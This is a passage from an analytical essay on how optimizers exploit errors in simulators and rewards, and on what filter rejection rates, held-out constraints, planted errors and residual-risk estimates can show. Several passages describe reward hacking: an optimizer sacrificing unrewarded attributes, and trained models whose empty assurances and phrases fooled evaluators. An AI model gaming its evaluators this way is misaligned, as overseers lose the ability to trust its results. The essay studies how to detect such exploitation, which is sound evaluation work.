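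One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's examples has four attributes whose squares may add up to at most 100. If none can be negative, the best state has 5 units of each, for a total of 20. An optimizer rewarded for only two of them raises those to 7.07 each and reduces the other two to zero, which lowers the total to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can become arbitrarily large if the omitted attributes can fall far enough and no gain in one attribute, however large, can make up for the losses in the others.

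One could treat accuracy as an attribute of this kind. A filter protects the accuracy of the headcount, but nothing protects the accuracy of the compliance estimate, so the optimizer would then sacrifice that accuracy for a higher predicted reward. This argument works only if the optimizer gains from the sacrifice. In the theorem it always does, because every attribute uses resources that the optimizer could use elsewhere. Simulator errors need not involve such a trade-off, and some, such as mixing up infectious and recovered people in the final count, don't change the predicted reward at all.

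*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's criticism that the theorem covers only rewards that omit attributes entirely. It shows that a reward can also fail when it depends on every attribute. In its simplest example, an AI system sets two railway switches, which gives four possible outcomes. The system values three of them exactly as people do but gives the fourth, a train crash, the highest value, so a strong optimizer always causes the crash. With ten switches there are 1,024 outcomes, and misjudging a single one in this way would still be enough to cause a disaster. Like the theorem on exploitability, this result proves that a disastrous error is possible, but not that training tends to produce one.

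They suggest limiting the optimization itself, for example with a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best few percent of options instead of taking the top one. In the earlier model with two kinds of error, picking at random from the top 1 percent of 10,000 plans lowers the overstatement from 5.4 to 3.8, almost as far as the filter's 3.7. It also lowers the invisible error from 2.7 to 1.9, whereas the filter raises it to 3.5. But when some plans really are better than others, a quantilizer usually doesn't pick the best one.

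### Where the comparison breaks down

An exact constraint is harder to get around than a learned check. No plan can make 92,000 people add up to 100,000, but the empty assurances in the mathematics experiment worked because they changed the evaluators' answers. Experiments with learned checks therefore probably exaggerate how easily a search could defeat a headcount. They also overstate the range of errors a headcount would catch, because a panel of judges can catch any error its members don't share, including kinds that nobody anticipated, while a headcount catches only one kind. The GenProg results also show that even an exact check is reliable only if the code that carries it out is correct.

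Reinforcement learning also optimizes for longer than a search for a closure schedule, which produces one plan. It makes many updates, and a trick that raises the reward on one problem carries over to the next, which is how empty phrases could spread through a model's answers long after its accuracy had peaked. A single search is less likely to go that far, though the robot planner on Wall overshot within 30 rounds. Late collapse is more relevant to policies that train inside a simulator for a long time, as the one for Taobao's search engine did.

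Finally, a simulator predicts events, so officials can count infections after the season and correct its errors. A reward assigns value to events, and no count shows how much a month without school mattered to a family. Predictions also have to obey rules that rewards don't. A reward function usually only has to stay within bounds, so a structural filter has almost nothing to check. Simulator errors can also accumulate faster. Over an effective horizon of h steps, a reward that is wrong by at most δ per step changes a policy's value by at most δh. An error of δ in the probabilities of what happens next can change it by almost δh² when δ is small enough, because one wrong step leads to a wrong situation for all the steps that follow. Over 100 steps the limits are 100δ and nearly 10,000δ, so experiments that score one response at a time can't show how much damage a small simulator error does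 to a long plan.

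## What can a rejection rate tell you when the constraints are weak?

Anyone who runs a filtered search can measure its rejection rate without carrying out any plans. The rate depends partly on how the plans were proposed, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean the filter is strict, and a low one doesn't necessarily mean the simulator is sound.

### One filter, three rejection rates

In the earlier model of selection, with one visible error, one invisible error and a tolerance of 0.5, the filter rejects about 62 percent of random plans.

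Winners of unfiltered searches over 10,000 plans each have an average visible error of 2.7, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The tolerance is three standard deviations below that average, so only about one winner in a thousand passes. A search that filters plans as it runs returns only plans that passed, so its winners have a rejection rate of zero.

When only one of ten equal errors is visible, the simulator overstates the unfiltered winner's value by 12.2. A tenth of this is visible, so the winner's visible error averages 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.95. The filter then rejects 81 percent of winners. It still rejects 62 percent of random plans, because that rate depends only on the visible error.

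| Errors that raise the predicted reward | Random plans rejected | Winners of an unfiltered search rejected | Winners of a filtered search rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 visible | 62% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 visible, 1 invisible | 62% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 1 visible, 3 invisible | 62% | 95% | 0% |
| 1 visible, 9 invisible | 62% | 81% | 0% |
| 1 invisible | 62% | 62% | 0% |

Each search has only one winner, so the winners' rejection rates have to be measured over many searches. Fifty searches would measure a rate of 81 percent to within about 11 points, enough to distinguish it from 62 percent. The winners' rate also depends on how many plans each search chooses from. With one error of each kind and only ten plans, the filter rejects 79 percent of winners instead of 99.9 percent.

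A looser tolerance sharpens the contrast. If the filter allows a visible error of up to 2, it rejects only 5 percent of random plans but 84 percent of the winners of an unfiltered search over 10,000 plans. Someone who tested the simulator on random plans would conclude that it rarely breaks the constraint, although an optimizer would usually find a plan on which it does.

Many optimizers, including the cross-entropy method from the robot experiments, also change their proposals during the search. If the filter removes failing plans from each batch before the optimizer draws the next, later proposals will mostly satisfy the constraint. When the spread of their visible errors has shrunk from 1 to 0.2, the rejection rate has fallen from 62 percent to about 1 percent, although the simulator and the filter have not changed.

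### What the gap reveals

The difference between the random rate and the winners' rate is more informative than either rate alone. The difference is zero when visible errors are unrelated to predicted reward, and it grows as they account for more of the variation in predicted reward. In the model, a rise from 62 to 81 percent means that visible error accounts for a tenth of that variation. If the rest of the variation is also error, a strict filter would leave about 95 percent of the overstatement, by the earlier square-root rule.

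That last condition is the weak point, because the rest could instead be real differences between plans. Consider two cities:

- In one, the true values of plans have a variance of 4, and each plan has one visible and one invisible error.
- In the other, all plans are equally good, and each has one visible and five invisible errors.

In both cities, predicted reward has a variance of 6, and visible error contributes one sixth of it. The filter therefore rejects 62 percent of random plans and 89 percent of unfiltered winners in each city. The best predicted reward among 10,000 plans also averages the same in both, 9.4 without the filter and 8.1 with it. We therefore can't tell the cities apart by counting rejections or comparing predicted rewards, even though the filtered winner's invisible error averages 1.6 in the first city and 8.0 in the second.

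A wide gap doesn't prove that visible errors raise the reward either. Suppose only the invisible error raises it, but visible and invisible errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because unfamiliar schedules cause both. The filter then rejects 95 percent of unfiltered winners, the same as in the table's row with three invisible errors. The gap shows that visible errors accompany high predictions, but explaining why requires other evidence.

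### When passing is evidence

Suppose a plan is as likely as not to be an exploit, meaning that it ranks first only because of a simulator error. A check catches a share c of exploits and rejects a share f of sound plans. If the plan passes, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that it is an exploit by

(1 − c) / (1 − f).

If the check never rejects a sound plan and catches 10 percent of exploits, a pass lowers the odds that the plan is an exploit from 1 to 0.9, or a probability of 47 percent. If it catches 90 percent, the probability falls to 9 percent. Passing the weaker check is therefore almost no evidence that a plan is sound, even though the result looks the same for both checks.

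A high rejection rate doesn't help if the check rejects exploits and sound plans equally often. If half the plans are exploits and the check rejects 62 percent of each kind, a surviving plan still has a 50 percent chance of being an exploit. If the check rejects 90 percent of exploits and 62 percent of sound plans, that chance falls to 21 percent, compared with 9 percent if it rejected no sound plans.

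If the search rejects plans that fail the check as it runs, the plan it returns will pass with probability 1 whether or not it is an exploit, so the pass doesn't change the odds of an exploit. The filter may still have helped by steering the search to a better plan. To account for that benefit, the starting odds should be based on the share of exploits among the plans that filtered searches return. You can't learn that share from the pass.

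### Zero violations and the rule of three

Suppose a simulator breaks the headcount on a share p of random schedules. The chance that n independent schedules all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. If 300 random schedules produce no violation, we can be 95 percent confident that p is below about 1 percent. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* attributes to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

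The 3/n approximation is slightly too high for small samples. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports no false admissions among 20 components and gives an exact upper limit of 13.9 percent, compared with 15 percent from 3/n. Counting each component separately under each test condition gives zero out of 54 and a limit of 5.4 percent. The experiment still contained only 20 components, and the paper treats the finer count as descriptive. Near-copies of a closure schedule don't count as separate trials either.

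The rule also doesn't limit the chance that a search will choose a schedule that breaks the headcount. After 300 clean trials, p could still be nearly 1 percent, and a search over 10,000 random schedules could include about 100 violations. If losing people raises the predicted reward, the search will probably choose one of them. For a 95 percent chance that the search includes no violations, p would have to be below 5 in a million. Showing that p is that low would take about 600,000 clean trials, 60 times the number of schedules in the search.

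A rejection rate also depends on what counts as a violation. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of treatments, advises asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) similarly notes that, in tests for harmful AI outputs, the scoring rule defines the event, so a stricter judge that flags borderline cases changes the rate being bounded. Changing a filter's tolerance has the same effect. If a simulator conserves the population by design, as the one by Murgai and colleagues does, passing a headcount check a million times provides no additional evidence.

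### One model in a million

At the other extreme, some constraints reject almost everything and still leave the important predictions open. Ecologists often have to forecast what a conservation measure will do to an ecosystem for which they have no population data. A common model is

dnᵢ/dt = nᵢ (rᵢ + Σⱼ αᵢⱼ nⱼ),

where nᵢ is the population of species i, rᵢ is its growth rate, and αᵢⱼ is the effect of each member of species j on species i. Researchers draw the growth rates and effects at random and calculate the populations at which nothing changes. They keep the draw if all these populations are positive (the model is feasible) and if the ecosystem returns to them after a small disturbance (it is stable). This filter rejects whole models rather than plans, but its rejection rate raises the same question.

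The rejection rate can be very high. *Unlocking ensemble ecosystem modelling for large and complex networks* (Vollert, Drovandi and Adams, 2024) cites a 15-species ecosystem for which fewer than one draw in a million was both feasible and stable.

Yet the two conditions put no limit on the size of any population. If one species in an accepted model becomes a thousand times more numerous, and its effect on every species, including itself, is divided by a thousand, every product αᵢⱼnⱼ stays the same. The populations still balance and the stability test gives the same result, so the filter accepts the new model too. Only the range from which the researchers draw the effects stops populations from being absurdly large or small.

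A rejection rate can be expressed as a number of yes-or-no facts, each of which halves the remaining possibilities. Keeping one draw in a million corresponds to about 20 such facts. A model of 15 species has 15 growth rates and up to 225 effects, so 20 facts can easily leave a particular forecast undecided.

Much of the wasted effort also comes from how the models are drawn. Vollert and colleagues replaced blind draws with a sampler that measures how badly each draw fails and moves the draws step by step towards acceptable values. In one case, this cut the computing time from 108 days to 6 hours without weakening the constraints, and it produced an equivalent collection of models.

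*Ecosystem knowledge should replace coexistence and stability assumptions in ecological network modelling* (Vollert, Drovandi and Adams, 2024) tested how much the choice of constraints matters. The researchers modelled a semi-arid Australian ecosystem with eight species or groups of species, in which managers remove half of the dingoes. They built four collections of models, each with a different filter, and asked whether there would be fewer small vertebrates after 35 days than there would be without the removal.

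| What the filter requires | Models that predict a decline |
|---|---|
| Feasible and stable | 92% |
| Stable, with long-run populations within limits set by experts | 55% |
| Populations within such limits during the observation period | 64% |
| The same, with no very rapid changes | 66% |

A manager who saw only the first row would be confident that removing dingoes harms small vertebrates, but the other rows leave the question nearly open. The experiment shows that a severe filter can produce near-unanimous predictions that other reasonable filters don't support. It doesn't show which filter is right, because nobody removed the dingoes to test the predictions.

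The feasibility and stability conditions may also reject good models. About half of the models in the last two collections were infeasible or unstable in the long run, although their populations behaved plausibly throughout the observation period. Ecosystems under pressure from climate change or invasive species may never settle into a balance. Unlike a headcount, which is true under any plan, long-run stability is an assumption about nature, so a high rejection rate can mean that the assumption is wrong.

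### When a sampler makes the possible look impossible

Economists who study oil prices face a similar problem. Their data show how prices, production and economic activity move together, but many combinations of underlying shocks would explain those movements equally well. To narrow the choice, they impose sign restrictions, such as requiring that a disruption to oil supply raise the price and lower production. The standard program draws combinations at random and keeps those that satisfy every restriction.

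Read and Zhu (2026) report in *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* that only 16 of 5 million draws passed in one oil-market model. They also examine another oil model with many restrictions. The data leave that model's basic coefficients uncertain, so the program tries many plausible sets of them, making 1,000 draws for each set. If none passes, it treats the restrictions as impossible for that set.

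By this test, the restrictions were possible for less than 1 percent of the plausible coefficient sets. Read and Zhu then used a sampler that penalizes violations smoothly, so that a near miss guides the next draw, and at the end discards any draws that still violate the restrictions. The figure rose to about 22 percent with the same number of draws, and to 26 percent with about 23,000. Neither sampler can find a draw that satisfies impossible restrictions, so the higher figures are closer to the truth, and the first figure made the evidence that the restrictions contradict the data look stronger than it was.

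If none of 1,000 random draws passes, it would be a mistake to conclude that no acceptable combination exists. By the rule of three, the share of acceptable combinations is probably below 0.3 percent, but it needn't be zero. If one combination in 10,000 were acceptable, 1,000 draws would miss all of them about 90 percent of the time. A planning team could make the same mistake by concluding from a long run of rejections that no closure schedule meets its constraints.

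A program can even avoid rejections altogether. Lanne, Luoto and Rybarczyk (2026), in *Inference in Tightly Identified and Large-Scale Sign-Restricted SVARs*, rewrite the model so that every draw satisfies the restrictions. If a response must be positive, for example, a program can draw any number z and use eᶻ, which is always positive. The rejection rate is then zero however tight the restrictions are. The same constraints can therefore have a rejection rate of nearly 100 percent in one program and zero in another.

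### Held-out constraints

A better test is to keep one valid constraint out of the search and apply it only to the winners. They aren't guaranteed to pass, so the result is evidence. For the city, the search might check only the total population, while the held-out constraint checks the number of residents in each age group.

In the model with ten errors, suppose the filter uses one constraint and a held-out constraint detects one of the other nine errors. The filtered search over 10,000 plans returns a winner that overstates by 10.9, and the held-out error averages 1.2. With the same tolerance of 0.5, the held-out constraint rejects 81 percent of these winners, compared with 62 percent of random plans. That gap is a sign of exploitation that the search's own filter can no longer provide. If the other eight errors resemble the held-out one, the nine errors the filter misses should total about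 9 × 1.2 = 10.8, nearly the whole overstatement.

The extrapolation depends on that resemblance, which is hard to justify. A held-out constraint can detect only errors that violate some constraint, and the most concerning errors violate none. Checking age-group totals would catch a simulator that moves people between age groups, but not one that overstates compliance. A failed check is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but passing gives only weak evidence of safety.

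The held-out constraint must also be new to the search. If the search already enforces every age-group total, the city's total follows by addition, so holding it out tests nothing. In the earlier table J, the held-out row must not be a combination of the rows in use. If a team keeps rerunning its search until the winner passes, the constraint has also become part of the search. Paleka and colleagues ran a kind of held-out test when they corrected forecasts with some consistency checks and found no reliable improvement on the other checks.

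### Planted errors

The Bayesian calculation requires the share of exploits that a check catches, which a team can measure by planting errors. The team copies the simulator, alters the copy so that it overstates compliance during long closures, and runs the filtered search in the copy. The original simulator then stands in for reality, so the team can measure the effect of the error without closing any schools. The overstatement that the planted error caused is the winner's predicted reward in the copy minus its predicted reward in the original.

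The measured catch rate depends on which errors the team plants. The headcount catches any planted error that loses more people than the tolerance allows, but none that only changes compliance. If 45 of 50 planted errors lose that many people and 5 only change compliance, the catch rate is 90 percent. If the numbers are reversed, it is 10 percent. A pass would then lower the probability of an exploit to 9 percent in the first case and 47 percent in the second, for the same filter and simulator. Reporting a catch rate for each kind of error avoids this problem, but doesn't show how common each kind is in the original simulator.

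*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* found that the traffic a constructed fault affected predicted its test results better than the share of a component's cells that had been altered. For a plan search, the equivalent of traffic is how often the search reaches plans on which the planted error matters, so any measure of the error's size should account for how often that happens. A huge error on schedules that no optimizer would consider is harmless, and a filter shouldn't get credit for catching it.

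### Overlap between checks

Two independent checks can be used to estimate how many bad plans both have missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking and releasing some fish and seeing what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose one check flags 40 plans, another flags 30, and 20 plans are on both lists. The second check has flagged half of the first check's plans. If it also flags half of all bad plans, there are 40 × 30 / 20 = 60 of them. Together the checks have flagged 50, so they have missed about 10.

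This assumes that the checks work independently and that all bad plans are equally easy to catch. Suppose instead that, of 100 bad plans, half are obvious and half are subtle, and each check catches 80 percent of the obvious ones and 10 percent of the subtle ones. On average, each check flags 45 plans, and 32.5 are flagged by both. The formula then gives a total of about 62 bad plans. Together the checks have found 57.5, so the formula implies that fewer than 5 remain, when the true number is 42.5.

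Structural checks on one simulator will often overlap like this, because a schedule far from the training data can make several totals wrong at once. The estimate leaves out bad plans that neither check can catch. High overlap can therefore mean that the two checks have caught nearly every bad plan, or that they miss the same ones, as the panels of AI judges did.

### Residual risk in software fuzzing

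Software testers have worked longest on estimating what a search has not yet found. A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to try to make it fail. After days without a failure, the tester wants to know the residual risk, the probability that the next input would reveal a new bug. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats this as a species-discovery problem, where each part of the tested software that an input reaches is a species.

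The classic tool is the Good–Turing estimator, which divides the number of species (here, parts of the program) seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 12 parts of the program have each been reached exactly once in 10,000 inputs, the estimated rate of new discoveries is 0.12 percent per input. This estimate can be more informative than the rule of three, which uses only the number of trials, because things seen only once indicate how much is still unseen.

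The Good–Turing estimator works badly when discoveries come in groups. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the hundredth input reaches a new region of a program and raises the number of parts reached by only one input from 4 to 1,021. The estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which can't be a probability. The paper's alternative estimator counts the inputs that reached such parts instead of the parts themselves, and rises only from 0.02 to 0.03. In tests on real software, its median error was a fifth of Good–Turing's.

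The remaining risk is harder to estimate when the fuzzer learns from earlier inputs. Modern fuzzers keep inputs that reached new code and generate variations of them, so the probability of finding a particular bug rises during the run. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. They found that estimators designed for random inputs substantially underestimate the risk. A tester who trusts these estimators may stop after a run that is orders of magnitude shorter than the one needed to reach the acceptable risk.

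An optimizer that refines its plans has the same property. In the Wall robot task, exploitation took over only after 11 iterations, so an estimate based on the first ten would have greatly understated the risk.

Existing corrections for adaptive bias disagree. Lee and Böhme tested three on eight programs. One gave estimates that were too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program and by about 2,600 on average. The other two gave estimates that were too high, by average factors of about 70 and 30. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to test whether related estimates become reliable late in a run, when the number of program parts seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. They will use generated programs whose reachable parts are known in advance, which serve the same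 purpose as planted errors.

Even a good estimate applies only to a similar search. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits its guarantee to attackers who have no more resources than the tester and no more efficient a fuzzer. Likewise, an estimate from a search over 10,000 closure schedules doesn't cover a search over a million schedules or one that uses a better optimizer.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a stricter version of the idea, an upper bound on the probability that an AI system's next output contains a kind of failure not seen before. The tester can check the bound after every trial and stop at any time without invalidating it. The basic method assumes that test tasks come from the same distribution as tasks in use, though an extension allows for known differences.

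In planning, each trial would have to be a complete search, because a city carries out the schedule a search selects, not a random one. Someone would also have to recognise each failure. Li and colleagues allow an automatic judge to replace some of the true labels, but not all. If the labels come only from a structural check, the bound covers new kinds of violation but not errors the check cannot see.

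### What to state beside the rate

A rejection rate is hard to interpret unless the report also states how the plans were proposed, how many there were, what the tolerance was, and whether the filter was inside the search. If the simulator satisfies a constraint by design, the report should state that too, because zero rejections are then uninformative. It should give separate rates for random plans and for the winners of unfiltered searches, and state how many repeated searches the second rate is based on.

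A useful report for the city might give the following results, with numbers invented here. The filter allowed a discrepancy of 500 people and rejected 62 percent of 10,000 random schedules. It also rejected 41 of 50 winners from unfiltered searches of 10,000 schedules each. When the filter ran inside the search, a check against age-group totals that the search had not used rejected 12 of 50 winners (24 percent), compared with 10 percent of random schedules. The filter caught all 20 planted errors that lost people and none of the 20 that changed compliance.

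A reader could see from such a report that optimization favours visible errors, that the filtered search still exploits some others, and that the checks offer no protection against a mistake about compliance. The size of that mistake would still be unknown, and finding it would take real outcomes rather than more rejection counts. In the two example cities with identical rejection rates, the filtered winner falls short of its prediction by about 1.7 in one and 8.1 in the other, so carrying out a single plan would usually tell the cities apart.
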